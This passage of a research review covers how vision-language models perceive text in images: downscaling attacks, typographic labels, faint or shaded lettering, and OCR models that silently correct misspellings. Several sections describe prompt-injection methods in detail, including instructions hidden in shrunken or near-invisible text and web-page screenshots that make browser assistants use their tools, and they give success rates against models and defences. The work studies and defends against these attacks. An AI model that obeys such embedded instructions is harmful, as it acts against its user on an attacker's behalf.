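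The cause is probably different from aliasing. In the row 8 4 8 4 6 2 6 2, the most obvious feature at full size is the fine striping, where neighbouring pixels within each half differ by 4. Averaging each group of four gives 6 4, which removes the stripes and leaves a difference that was already in the original, between the lighter left half and the darker right half. If the letters in the test images are coarse patterns of this kind, shrinking removes the texture that hides them.

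The study's defence tests fit this explanation. In tests of a smaller Qwen model on a separate set of 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without any defence. Smoothing, area averaging, JPEG compression and two other generic treatments left the rate between 67% and 69%. A filter that removes fine detail protects against aliasing but cannot remove a coarse pattern.

Comparing an image with smaller versions of itself worked better. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, that reads the full-size image and nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if text missing from the full-size version appears consistently in the smaller ones. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker had one round to adapt to the detector, ScaleGuard still cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 images.

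ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test, but with a sample that small, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. It also has to read every image ten times. The absolute success rates also depend heavily on the judge. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the undefended rate fell from 61.4% to 15.7%, which suggests that many of the original successes were only partial readings.

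### How realistic a 64-pixel image is

Zhao and colleagues call the reduction to 64 pixels a stress test, and they also repeated the comparison at three larger sizes. The table lists their results alongside reductions documented by two companies, including one described in Cohere's *image inputs*.

| Setting | Original, in pixels | Shrunken version | Reduction per side | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
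| Zhao and colleagues, main test | 512 × 512 | 64 × 64 | 8 times | 58.75% |
| Same images | 512 × 512 | 128 × 128 | 4 times | 17.68% |
| Same images | 512 × 512 | 224 × 224 | 2.3 times | 6.85% |
| Same images | 512 × 512 | 336 × 336 | 1.5 times | 5.60% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 at high detail | 6,000 × 6,000 | About 1,600 × 1,600 | 3.75 times | Not tested |
| Cohere, high detail | 10,000 × 20,000 | 1,024 × 2,048 | 9.8 times | Not tested |

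Cohere's example shows that an eightfold reduction can happen in practice, but the image in it starts out huge and is still far larger than 64 pixels afterward. Even OpenAI's lowest detail setting for GPT-6 Astra allows 512 pixels. None of these services would shrink the study's test images, so the models would receive the version in which they usually missed the text. Reductions to 224 and 336 pixels are more realistic, since many early open VLMs used image encoders with those input sizes. No model exceeded 10.7% at either size.

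An application that sends thumbnails to a model to save money would be the closest real case to the main test. At 128 pixels the average was 17.68%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 30.7% and Gemini-3-Flash only 7.0%, so the risk would depend on the model.

All the originals were 512 pixels wide, so the final size and the amount of shrinking changed together. The results therefore can't show whether a much larger image designed to be shrunk eightfold to 512 pixels would hide an instruction equally well. Trail of Bits' demonstrations are better evidence about large images, because real services shrank them.

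Zhao and colleagues also placed their images on web pages and had two AI agents use the pages. Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, against a baseline of 37.33%, and GPT-4o did so in 30.33%, against 12.67%. Harmful actions rose much less, from 2.33% to 4.00% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 1.67% to 3.67% for GPT-4o. With 300 cases per condition, these are five and six extra cases, which could easily be chance.

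### Small print that disappears

The same calculations cause a more ordinary problem. Suppose the bus company scans a printed A4 timetable at 300 dots per inch, giving an image of 2,480 × 3,508 pixels. A footnote in six-point type, about 25 pixels high in the scan, says that the last bus does not run on public holidays. A passenger can zoom in and read it easily.

Based on the companies' published size limits, the footnote text would be about 16 pixels high on Anthropic's high-resolution models, 15 at Cohere's high detail setting and 9 on Anthropic's standard models. At OpenAI's lowest setting it would be less than 4 pixels high, and a small letter such as "e" would be about 2. The much larger departure times could remain readable, so the model might correctly report a bus at 23:40 but leave out the exception in the footnote. These sizes don't measure how often models misread the text, and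 a model may read small letters better or worse than a person does.

A better resizing method cannot prevent this loss. Area averaging turns the row 9 9 1 9 into a 7, the same value it gives for plain grey paper, so the result doesn't distinguish thin strokes from grey paper, and enlarging it cannot restore the letters.

In *Using the Vision API*, a contributor to OpenAI's developer forum suggests that developers shrink an image to the size the model will receive and check whether the text is still legible before they send it. OpenAI advises against GPT-5.6's "high" setting for tasks that need the original resolution. The model has a separate "original" setting for those tasks.

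Cutting the page into pieces also helps. If the developer sends the scan as four quarters, each shrinks half as much on Anthropic's standard models, and the footnote is about 19 pixels high instead of 9. The four quarters together take about four times as many patches as the whole page. A cut can separate the footnote from the departure it qualifies, so the model may need the whole page as well.

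## Writing inside the picture that people and models see differently

A person and a model can read the writing in a picture differently even when they receive the same pixels. The model may identify an object by the label stuck to it instead of by what the object is. It may read writing too faint for most people to notice, or miss a word that most people read easily. These failures differ from ordinary OCR errors, in which a program misreads a character of clear print.

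### Labels that contradict the object

The best-known example is from 2021 and involves CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. To classify a picture, CLIP converts the picture and each candidate caption into lists of numbers, then picks the caption whose list is most similar to the picture's. Goh and colleagues found that sticking a handwritten label on an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever was written on the label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, quotes their description of this behaviour as "reading first, looking later".

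Later work traced the error to certain attention heads in the last layers of CLIP's encoder. Attention heads move information between parts of the picture, and these copy the written word into the summary that CLIP compares with the labels. Larger versions of CLIP have the same weakness.

The 2021 result still matters because many VLMs use CLIP as their vision encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text in an image still shifts the output of these encoders towards the word's meaning and away from the object. Adjusting the responsible parts of the encoder, without retraining it, helped several recent VLMs answer more questions correctly about pictures with misleading text. This suggests that at least part of the error starts in the encoder rather than in the language model.

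*SCAM* (2025) is a set of photographs for measuring the effect. Nine contributors photographed objects with handwritten words, and each scene also has a version without the word and one with the same word added digitally, so any difference in accuracy between the versions must come from the word. Accuracy fell by an average of 26% across 99 models, according to *Not What You Asked For*, and digital words reduced it about as much as handwritten ones.

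*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) tested encoders alone. The baseline encoders identified the right object 48.31% of the time when misleading text was added to photographs from ImageNet, a standard classification test. The paper's encoder receives a question along with the picture, and it did much better when the question included an instruction to ignore the text. A typical VLM's encoder processes the picture without the question, so an instruction to ignore text reaches only the language model, after the text has influenced the encoder's description of the object.

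### A single word or a full instruction

In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) printed two kinds of text on photographs. One was a single misleading word, such as "sorry", and the other was an instruction to give that word as the answer. They then asked 14 VLMs about the category, colour, number or size of the objects shown, and counted an attack as successful only if the model's reply matched the word exactly.

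Single words had little effect, but instructions had a large effect on some models. This is consistent with the SCAM result, because "sorry" is not a plausible answer to a question about what a photograph shows, and the name of another object would be a more likely mistake.

The table shows how often five of the models obeyed an instruction to answer "sorry". The middle column gives the rate when the lettering was 25% opaque.

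| Model | Full opacity | 25% opacity | Full opacity, but the user says to ignore text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90% | 49% | 42% |
| LLaVA-1.6-72B | 69% | 25% | 34% |
| Ovis2-16B | 39% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | Not tested | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | Not tested | 50% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models prioritize instructions in a picture over the user's. The last column supports this for some models at most. When the user said to ignore text, GPT-4o followed the user in most cases and Ovis2-16B always did, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the instructions in the picture half the time.

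Small models such as LLaVA-1.6-7B could usually copy out the instruction when asked but almost never obeyed it, so the ability to read the instruction does not explain the differences between models. The strict scoring may understate how often small models obeyed, since one that put "sorry" inside a longer sentence would count as having resisted. The word that the instruction asked for also mattered. GPT-4o answered "unknown" in 77% of cases but "suicide" in only 0.5%, probably because its safety training discourages the second answer.

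All of these models are now old. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) again finds that VLMs differ widely in how easily instructions written in an image affect them, and concludes that no single defence will suit every model.

### Writing too faint for people to notice

Cheng and colleagues also tried to hide the instruction from people by making the letters 25% opaque, near-black on black (5 on the scale from 0 to 255) or near-white on white (250). When asked to output the instruction in the image, most models still copied it exactly and did so often, especially when the letters were near-black or near-white.

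The paper describes all three versions as nearly imperceptible to people, but it reports no test with human viewers. That description is doubtful for the 25% version. By the compositing formula, black lettering with an alpha of 0.25 appears on white as a light grey of 191, which most people could read at a normal size, though it would be harder to spot on a busy photograph. The description is much more plausible for the near-white letters, which differ from their background by only 5 levels out of 255.

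A model has some advantages here. It receives the difference of 5 as an exact number, while what a person sees also depends on the screen, its brightness and the light in the room. A plain background also has no other detail to obscure the letters.

The experiment shows that models can find faint writing when asked to look for an instruction. It doesn't show how often they would obey the near-black or near-white versions while doing another task. The only figures on obedience are for 25% opacity, where the fainter lettering cut the success rate by about half or more.

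### Faint instructions in a web browser

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) reported the same problem in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can answer questions about a screenshot of a web page. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which also makes a web browser. In their demonstration, a web page contained an instruction in a colour close to that of the background. When the user took a screenshot of the page and asked about it, the assistant treated the instruction as part of the user's request and could use the browser's tools to carry it out.

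The screenshot contained the same pixels as the screen, so the attack needed no transparency or resizing. Chaikin and Sahib say people cannot perceive the text, but they describe no test of this and give no success rate. They also could not tell whether the VLM read the text itself or received it from a separate OCR program. If OCR extracted it, the demonstration shows little about how well VLMs see, because an OCR program may increase the contrast before reading.

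Their second example used only visible text. In the Fellou browser, asking the assistant to visit a page was enough to send the page's visible text to the model, which could then follow instructions in it. Faint text makes the user less likely to notice an attack, but the attack works because the assistant does not separate the user's words from the page's.

Brave had a commercial interest in the subject because it competes with both browsers and was planning its own AI browsing features. It told Perplexity about the flaw on October 1, 2025, 20 days before publishing the details. Brave's timeline lists no date for a fix.

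### Contrast and spatial frequency

Whether someone can see a pattern depends on its contrast and on its spatial frequency, which is how often it alternates between light and dark over a given distance. Thin strokes and sharp edges have high spatial frequencies, and broad, soft shading has low ones.

Researchers measure spatial frequency in human vision in cycles per degree of the visual field, where one degree is about the width of a fingertip at arm's length. Doubling the viewing distance doubles the frequency of everything in a picture. Fine print then becomes too fine to see, while broad shapes may become easier to recognise. A model has no viewing distance, so the frequencies it receives depend only on the pixels.

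Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted a standard eyesight test for eight open VLMs. They made images of random noise, each limited to a narrow range of frequencies, and asked the model whether it could see a pattern. They repeated this at 160 contrast levels and with 25 versions of the question. For each frequency, they fitted the share of "yes" answers at contrast c with this curve:

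P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

Here α sets how much contrast the model needs, and β sets how steeply its answers change from "no" to "yes". The threshold is the contrast at which P(c) reaches 50%, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. A model with a threshold of 0.02 therefore has a sensitivity of 50.

People are most sensitive to patterns of around 4 to 6 cycles per degree, which repeat every 11 to 16 pixels at the study's scale of 64 pixels per degree. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to broad patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched the human curve in both shape and height.

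The human curve came from earlier research, so people did not view the same images under the same conditions as the models. The wording of the question also changed the results considerably. The fitted curve assumes that a model never answers "yes" when the contrast is zero, so a model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the image would appear better at detecting low contrast than it is.

### Faint and coloured words

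Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, showed four older open VLMs single words, rather than noise, at different sizes and contrasts and asked what each word was. Accuracy rose sharply within a narrow range of contrast, and where that range fell depended on the model and the font size. A small change in shade can therefore make a word legible to one model while another still misses it. The study did not test human readers, so it cannot show whether any of the models reads fainter words than people do.

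A second experiment used paragraphs in which one wrong answer stayed black while the rest of the text faded. As the contrast dropped, IDEFICS2-8B included the wrong answer in 36% of its replies, up from 24%. Ide and colleagues see this as evidence that low contrast makes models rely on whatever stands out. But IDEFICS2-8B and both LLaVA models scored close to zero on the task in every condition. Qwen2-VL-7B, the only model that did the task reasonably well, included the wrong answer in 6 of 100 replies, up from 4.

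Colour had a clearer effect in short sentences that mixed praise and criticism. The models rated each sentence as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Colouring the positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average rating by up to 0.42 compared with all-black text, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. These are the largest shifts among 36 combinations of colour and word type. The two LLaVA models' ratings barely changed.

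The effect also depended on how the text was arranged. When longer texts had all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other, Qwen2-VL-7B always followed the second half, regardless of colour. Ide and colleagues assume that people treat such colours as decoration, but they did not ask any people. Someone skimming a page of feedback with the criticism in red might also form a more negative impression.

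### Two phrases in the same letters

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on writing that people can read but models cannot. Each image in their paper, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, contains two phrases of the same length, one on top of the other. Thin outlines form the letters of one phrase, and soft shading forms the letters of the other. In the example that gave the paper its title, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN". The lettering comes from Decoy Font, a typeface designed to distract models with the outlines while people read the shading.

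Ten people and six VLMs transcribed 300 of these images at 512 × 512 and 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives the share of phrases they copied exactly. The models' figures are ranges across the six models and two prompts.

| Phrase | People, 512 pixels | Models, 512 pixels | People, 64 pixels | Models, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Shading | 96.3% | 0–1.0% | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

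The test covered recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but not flagships such as GPT-6 Astra. One prompt asked for all the text in the image. The other said there were two phrases, described how each was drawn, and told the model to imagine the image blurred. Even with the second prompt, no model copied more than 1% of the shaded phrases at 512 pixels.

The detailed prompt made most models report a second phrase more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reported an average of 1.99 phrases per image, up from 1.09. The second phrase sometimes had a few correct letters, but it usually had nothing to do with the shading. So telling a model that a picture contains hidden text can lead it to invent some, even if the real text is in the pixels it received.

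The human figures are probably a little inflated. Each participant saw images at both sizes, and İncidelen and colleagues do not say in what order. Someone who had already read a shaded phrase in the small version could recognise it more easily in the large one. Participants could also squint or lean back, while the models had one fixed view. Neither advantage comes close to explaining a gap of 95 percentage points.

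*SemVink* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found the same pattern with words and objects hidden in ordinary-looking scenes. VLMs recognised 0% to 5.36% of the hidden content at full size, and 91.07% to 100% after the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. Hints and worked examples did not help at full size. Asking models to squint also almost always failed on a sample image containing the words "New York".

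İncidelen and colleagues suggest that models might have similar trouble with watermarks, stamps and archival documents. An example would be a bus timetable with "WITHDRAWN" in pale letters across the departure times. The result may not carry over, though, because stamps usually have sharp edges and the shaded letters in the test didn't. The study also used only one style of lettering.

### Words made from scenery

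Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, tested whether VLMs used for content moderation can find words disguised as part of a scene. Their benchmark, CamHarmTI, has more than 4,500 posts, each pairing a picture with text that seems harmless until the reader finds the word hidden in the picture. The word is hidden in one of three ways: objects such as seashells spell it out, the people and things in the scene are arranged to form its letters, or slight changes in brightness trace it across the picture.

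| Disguise | People told to look | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects spell the word | 97.0% | 90.6% | 70.4% | 97.8% |
| The scene's layout forms the word | 95.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 89.3% |
| Brightness traces the word | 98.3% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 76.4% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both read every word when it was plain black text on white, so the disguise caused the failures. The paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 2.10%, but the results table lists that figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored best of the 12 models on words formed by a scene's layout.

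The human scores in the table come from four people who knew that the pictures contained hidden words. Another 114 people, who did not know this, each judged whether six posts were harmful. Their accuracy ranged from about 64% to 89%, depending on the disguise and on whether they used a phone or a computer. Because they were judging harm, these results don't show how many people would notice the hidden word without being told about it.

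The way Li and colleagues chose their pictures also widens the gap. An automatic score favoured pictures in which OCR found the word more easily in a shrunken copy than at full size, and people then checked that the word was legible. The benchmark therefore shows that hidden words can be easy for people to read and almost impossible for models, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on social media.

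The last column of the table shows that models can learn to read these words. Li and colleagues trained only the vision encoder, using 500 pictures of each kind. Training just the encoder's early layers worked almost as well as training all of it. A larger language model did not bring a similar improvement, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 0.6% of the words formed by a scene's layout. The same methods generated the training and test pictures, so the trained model might still miss words disguised in other ways.

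*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) describes a similar approach of training a model to read such text from the original image alone. It contrasts this with systems that learn when to zoom in or out while answering a question.

### Words that exist only in motion

Text in a video can be easy to read even if no single frame contains it. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces 451 videos made from random black and white dots. In the 210 videos with words, the dots inside the letters drift in one direction and the dots outside drift in the other. People group dots that move together, so they see the letters while the video plays but only random dots when it is paused.

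Six people identified about 98% of the words, objects and scenes in the videos, while the 29 models in the results table, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified none. Some models in the Qwen family kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video showed.

Many systems give a model only some of a video's frames, which alone could make the words unreadable. In a test with three people, accuracy on words fell from 95.8% at 20 frames per second to 35.8% at 10 and 0% at 1. But when Upadhyay and colleagues gave four of the models up to 30 frames per second, those models still scored 0%.

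The models did much better when another program detected the motion for them. Upadhyay and colleagues used optical flow, which estimates how each part of a picture moves between frames, and drew the edges of the moving areas onto the frames. GPT-4o then read 56% of the words, and Qwen2-VL-7B read 51%. Both models could recognise the letters once the outlines were visible, so they had been failing to compare the frames.

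Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture prevents them from making this comparison. They trained two models on 400 of the videos, and both still scored 0% on the rest. This supports their view, but a model could fail to learn the skill from so few examples even if its architecture allows it. They did not test any models from 2026.

### Whether spatial frequency explains both failures

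VLMs may rely mainly on fine edges, which could explain both why they read writing in thin, faint strokes that people overlook and why they miss writing in broad, shaded shapes that people see.

The shaded writing fits this explanation well. Shrinking an image removes its fine edges, and models that failed on the large images in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* read almost every shaded phrase once the images were shrunk. Shrinking also helped in *SemVink* and with the two CamHarmTI disguises that models found hard. Words spelled out in objects have clearer edges, and models read most of them without help.

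However, shrinking the image both removes the outlines and makes the shaded letters smaller, which raises their spatial frequency in the pixels the model receives. At an eighth of the original width, shading that changed over 40 pixels changes over 5. The models may have failed on the large images because the outlines interfered, or because they are poor at detecting such broad patterns. Showing the shaded phrase alone at full size would help distinguish these explanations, but İncidelen and colleagues did not test the two layers separately.

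Some evidence supports each possibility. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used noise patterns with no outlines that could interfere, yet most models were still less sensitive than people to the broad patterns. On the other hand, Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to a picture helped models find words formed by the layout of a scene. If fine detail of any kind were the problem, the noise should have made the task harder, because it adds fine detail. It may have helped by disrupting the recognisable hair, clothes and objects that otherwise interfered with finding the words.

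Spatial frequency alone cannot explain why a model reads faint writing that a person doesn't. A near-white letter has the same shape as a black letter of the same size, so it has the same spatial frequencies, but at lower contrast. The explanation would also require the model to need less contrast than the person at the frequencies of thin strokes. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that some models need less contrast than people for fine noise patterns, but none of these studies compared people and models reading the same faint letters.

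Such a comparison would not be difficult, because Cheng and colleagues tested faint writing on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, and the contrast test also included both models. No one has tested human readers yet, so the shared explanation has good support for shaded writing but only indirect support for faint writing.

The moving dots need a different explanation because, in a single frame, the dots inside and outside the letters have the same spatial frequencies, so blurring or shrinking the frame can't reveal the word.

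For still pictures, the results suggest that a system that checks only one image size can miss writing that another size would show.

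## OCR errors and silent correction of text

A VLM that transcribes a page may correct a misspelled word even when every letter is clearly legible in its input. The transcription then differs from the page without looking wrong. Mistakes made by traditional OCR programs, such as a digit in the middle of a word, are more often easy to spot.

### Recognising characters and predicting words

A traditional recogniser such as Tesseract or docTR finds the lines of text on a page and identifies the characters in each line, mainly from their shapes. It can output only characters from a fixed set, and the length of a line limits how many. If a smudge makes the "i" in "service" look like a 1, it may output "serv1ce".

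A VLM transcribes text one fragment at a time, calculating how likely each possible next fragment is given the image and the text it has written so far. Its language prior is its expectation of which words are likely regardless of what the image shows. After "No bus", the word "service" is far more likely than "serv1ce", so a VLM will often transcribe "service" correctly even when the word is smudged. If the page really says "sevrice", the same expectation can cause the VLM to write "service" instead.

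*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM built for reading documents. When the page contained "ayreadl", the model output "already". When it contained "eepetadr", a scrambled form of "repeated", the model output "expected", which is neither the printed word nor the original one. A spellchecker would flag an error like "serv1ce" but accept "expected", so finding the second error requires comparing the text with the image.

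### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) measures how far a transcription differs from a reference text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters.

Suppose a footnote in the bus company's timetable contains a typo, "No sevrice on public holidays". The reference transcription has 5 words and 29 characters, including spaces.

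| Output | Mistake | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service on public holidays | Corrected spelling | 1/5 = 20% | 2/29 = 6.9% |
| No sevr1ce on public holidays | Misread character | 1/5 = 20% | 1/29 = 3.4% |
| sevrice on public holidays | Missing word | 1/5 = 20% | 3/29 = 10.3% |

All three outputs have the same WER, although the first would help most passengers and the last would leave them waiting for a bus that isn't coming. The first output would score 0% if the reference contained the intended spelling, "service". Most OCR tests use text without mistakes, so a model that reads a word and a model that guesses it correctly get the same score.

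### Legible pages with altered words

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) built a test called FaithC4 to separate reading from guessing. They took 1,455 single-page texts from the web (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean), changed about 5% of the characters and rendered the altered texts as clean, legible page images. The altered text was the reference, so a system lost points for correcting it.

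They made three kinds of change, each on separate copies of the pages:

- Scrambling, which shuffles the letters inside a word, as in "sdanartd" for "standard"
- Lookalikes, which replace letters with similar ones, as in "stsndord"
- Random letters, as in "xkpmewqi"

The Chinese pages had no scrambled version because Chinese does not put spaces between words. Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems: eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialised in OCR, and the traditional programs Tesseract and docTR. They compared each system's WER on the altered pages with its WER on the originals.

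On English pages, WER rose by at most 0.72 percentage points for the traditional programs, 0.1 to 3.4 points for the OCR-specialised VLMs, and up to 6.9 points for the general-purpose VLMs. The table shows results for eight of the systems on English pages with scrambled words.

| System | Type | Rise in WER, points | Share of errors on scrambled words that restored the original | Errors per 100 words, original page | Errors per 100 unchanged words, altered page |
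|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional | 0.12 | 0% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.13 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.17 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR VLM | 0.61 | 16.2% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 1.94 | 24.0% | 0.73 | 2.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 3.31 | 31.3% | 0.40 | 2.93 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR VLM | 3.42 | 58.6% | 0.42 | 3.76 |
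| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 6.90 | 46.4% | 1.34 | 7.89 |

olmOCR got 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, and 58.6% of those errors restored the original spelling, so it corrected about 2.8% of the scrambled words. By the same calculation, InternVL corrected about 4.8% of them, the most of any system. The paper describes figures like the 58.6% as shares of all scrambled words, but they are shares of the errors.

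### Errors in the unchanged words

The last two columns show that altering a few words also led to mistakes elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B made 7.3 times as many errors on the unchanged words of an altered page as on an original page, and olmOCR made about nine times as many.

Errors in the unscrambled words account for most of the rise in WER. An average English page had 599 words, about 44 of them scrambled. At the rates in the table, Qwen3-VL-4B would make about 14 extra errors in the other 555 words but restore the spelling of only one scrambled word every two pages. The rise in WER is therefore a poor measure of silent correction.

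Lee and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of error share a cause, because systems that restored more spellings generally made more errors elsewhere. They do not break down the errors in unchanged words, which could include skipped lines as well as substituted words. Someone who proofreads only the odd-looking words on a page would miss most of these errors either way.

Lee and colleagues also say that traditional programs did best, and general-purpose VLMs worst, in all three languages. Their results support this for English, with some exceptions, but not for Korean or Chinese. Random letters in Korean raised Tesseract's word error rate by 3.59 points, more than any other system's, and Tesseract already got 40% of the unaltered Korean text wrong. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate fell slightly on altered pages while Tesseract's rose.

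### Inside one model

To find where the corrections arise, Lee and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 successive layers. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to name it. The model restored the original spelling of 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters, but never did so for random letters, which don't resemble any word.

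They then compared the model's internal numbers just before it began its answer, for the original and altered versions of each page. A cosine similarity of 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.999 up to layer 12 and fell from layer 16 onward. By the last layer it averaged 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalikes and 0.32 for random letters.

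Of the 20 scrambled words the model corrected, 19 were in the quarter of cases with the highest similarity in the last layer. In some early and late layers, the model gave the scrambled word's part of the image up to 2.14 times as much weight as it gave the original word, so lack of attention to the scrambled word did not explain the corrections.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model corrects a word when the alteration barely changes its internal representation. But the last layer directly determines the first token of the answer. If the model is about to write "standard" for both the original and the altered word, its last-layer representations should be similar, so the similarity may be a sign of the correction and not its cause. Testing the explanation would require changing the representation and checking whether the answer changes too.

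The model restored short words more often than long ones. It corrected 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff between seven and eight letters, but the model corrected only two seven-letter words, so the decline could equally be gradual.

Text in an image may affect different models at different depths. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) compared how models process images with and without their text. The difference peaked about halfway through the layers in Qwen models, which roughly matches the FaithC4 result, but in the first quarter of the layers in Phi-4 and InternVL.

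### Why Gemini-3-Flash is an exception

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between systems to the strength of each system's language priors. They assumed that these priors are strongest in general-purpose VLMs, weaker in OCR-specialised ones and almost absent in traditional programs, but did not measure their strength.

General-purpose VLMs were not always more prone to correcting text than models specialised in OCR. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose VLM, restored none of the scrambled words, and its WER on English rose by at most 0.23 points. Restored spellings made up the largest shares of errors for two OCR specialists, olmOCR (58.6%) and LightOnOCR (53.7%). Larger language models did not consistently do worse, even though they might be expected to have stronger priors. Across the three kinds of change, WER rose by an average of 1.92 points for the 4-billion-parameter version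 of Qwen3-VL and 1.38 points for the 30-billion version.

The prior may matter mainly when the visual evidence is weak. Liang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-OCR, which can represent a page in more or less detail while using the same language model. They compared its precision on ordinary text and on pages containing only random letter strings.

| Level of detail | Ordinary text | Random letters | Difference, points |
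|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% | 68 |
| Small | 95.2% | 42.1% | 53 |
| Base | 97.9% | 61.7% | 36 |

More visual detail nearly halved the gap, although the language model stayed the same. If Gemini-3-Flash extracts more detail from a page than the other VLMs, it would guess less often. Its results in Korean are consistent with this. Its error rate was 4.85% on unaltered Korean, against 0.34% on English, and the alterations raised its error rate by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Google could also have trained it to copy text literally, but nobody outside the company can check this.

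Pages of random letters test more than the language prior, because they are also unlike anything the model saw in training. Liang and colleagues found that most of the VLMs they tested lost 40 to 60 points of precision on such pages, while PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, lost about 5. MinerU, which also finds and reads text in separate steps, scored under 10% because it treated the whole page as one block. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports a similar weakness in photographs, where models read real words correctly but failed on meaningless ones.

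### Telling the model not to correct

Lee and colleagues also warned two models that the page might contain typos and told them to copy everything exactly. The warning reduced the rise in WER caused by scrambled words from 2.04 to 1.07 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 points for Qwen3.5-4B. But errors on unaltered pages increased, from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The paper's main results show a rise of 3.31 points for Qwen3-VL-4B without the warning, rather than 2.04, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

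In a separate test on 150 real documents, systems had to extract Amazon product codes, ten-character strings that can't be predicted from context. Systems that used OCR to read the page and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median F1 score of 93.5%, compared with 68.6% for VLMs that worked directly from the images. F1 combines the share of codes a system found with the share of its answers that were correct.

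This comparison favours the two-step approach, because the VLMs working alone were small (2 to 4 billion parameters) and did not have Claude's help. A fairer comparison would also give Claude the page images. Still, docTR reached 96.1% in the two-step setup, so text from a traditional OCR program was accurate enough for almost all the codes.

### Greek and Arabic editions

Traditional OCR is not always more accurate than a VLM, and in one study the training data made more difference than the type of system. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs and two traditional recognisers on 90 pages of Ancient Greek and 140 pages of Arabic from printed books. Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on similar books, had the lowest median character error rate in Arabic (3.1%) and tied with LightOnOCR for the lowest in Greek (4.1%). Tesseract, the other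 traditional recogniser, was trained mainly on modern or artificial print. It had the highest rate in Arabic (24.6%) and did worse than most of the VLMs in Greek.

Only the VLMs got stuck repeating text, inserted formatting code or switched to the wrong alphabet. When they replaced one word with another, the replacement was also more often a real word.

Karamolegkou and colleagues then made clean page images with altered text. Changing the word order had little effect, but at the highest level of character changes the median character error rate rose by 11 to 42 points for the VLMs and by 3 to 6 points for the traditional recognisers. The traditional recognisers may have been affected because they too learn which letters tend to occur together.

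For three of the VLMs, the study also measured how much the image raised the probability of each fragment the model wrote. If language priors alone caused the wrong words, the image should contribute little to them. In Greek, the image contributed less to olmOCR's substituted words than to its ordinary misreadings, while Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern. A fluent but wrong word can therefore be a visual mistake and does not prove that the model ignored the page.

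### Names in the Uruguayan archives

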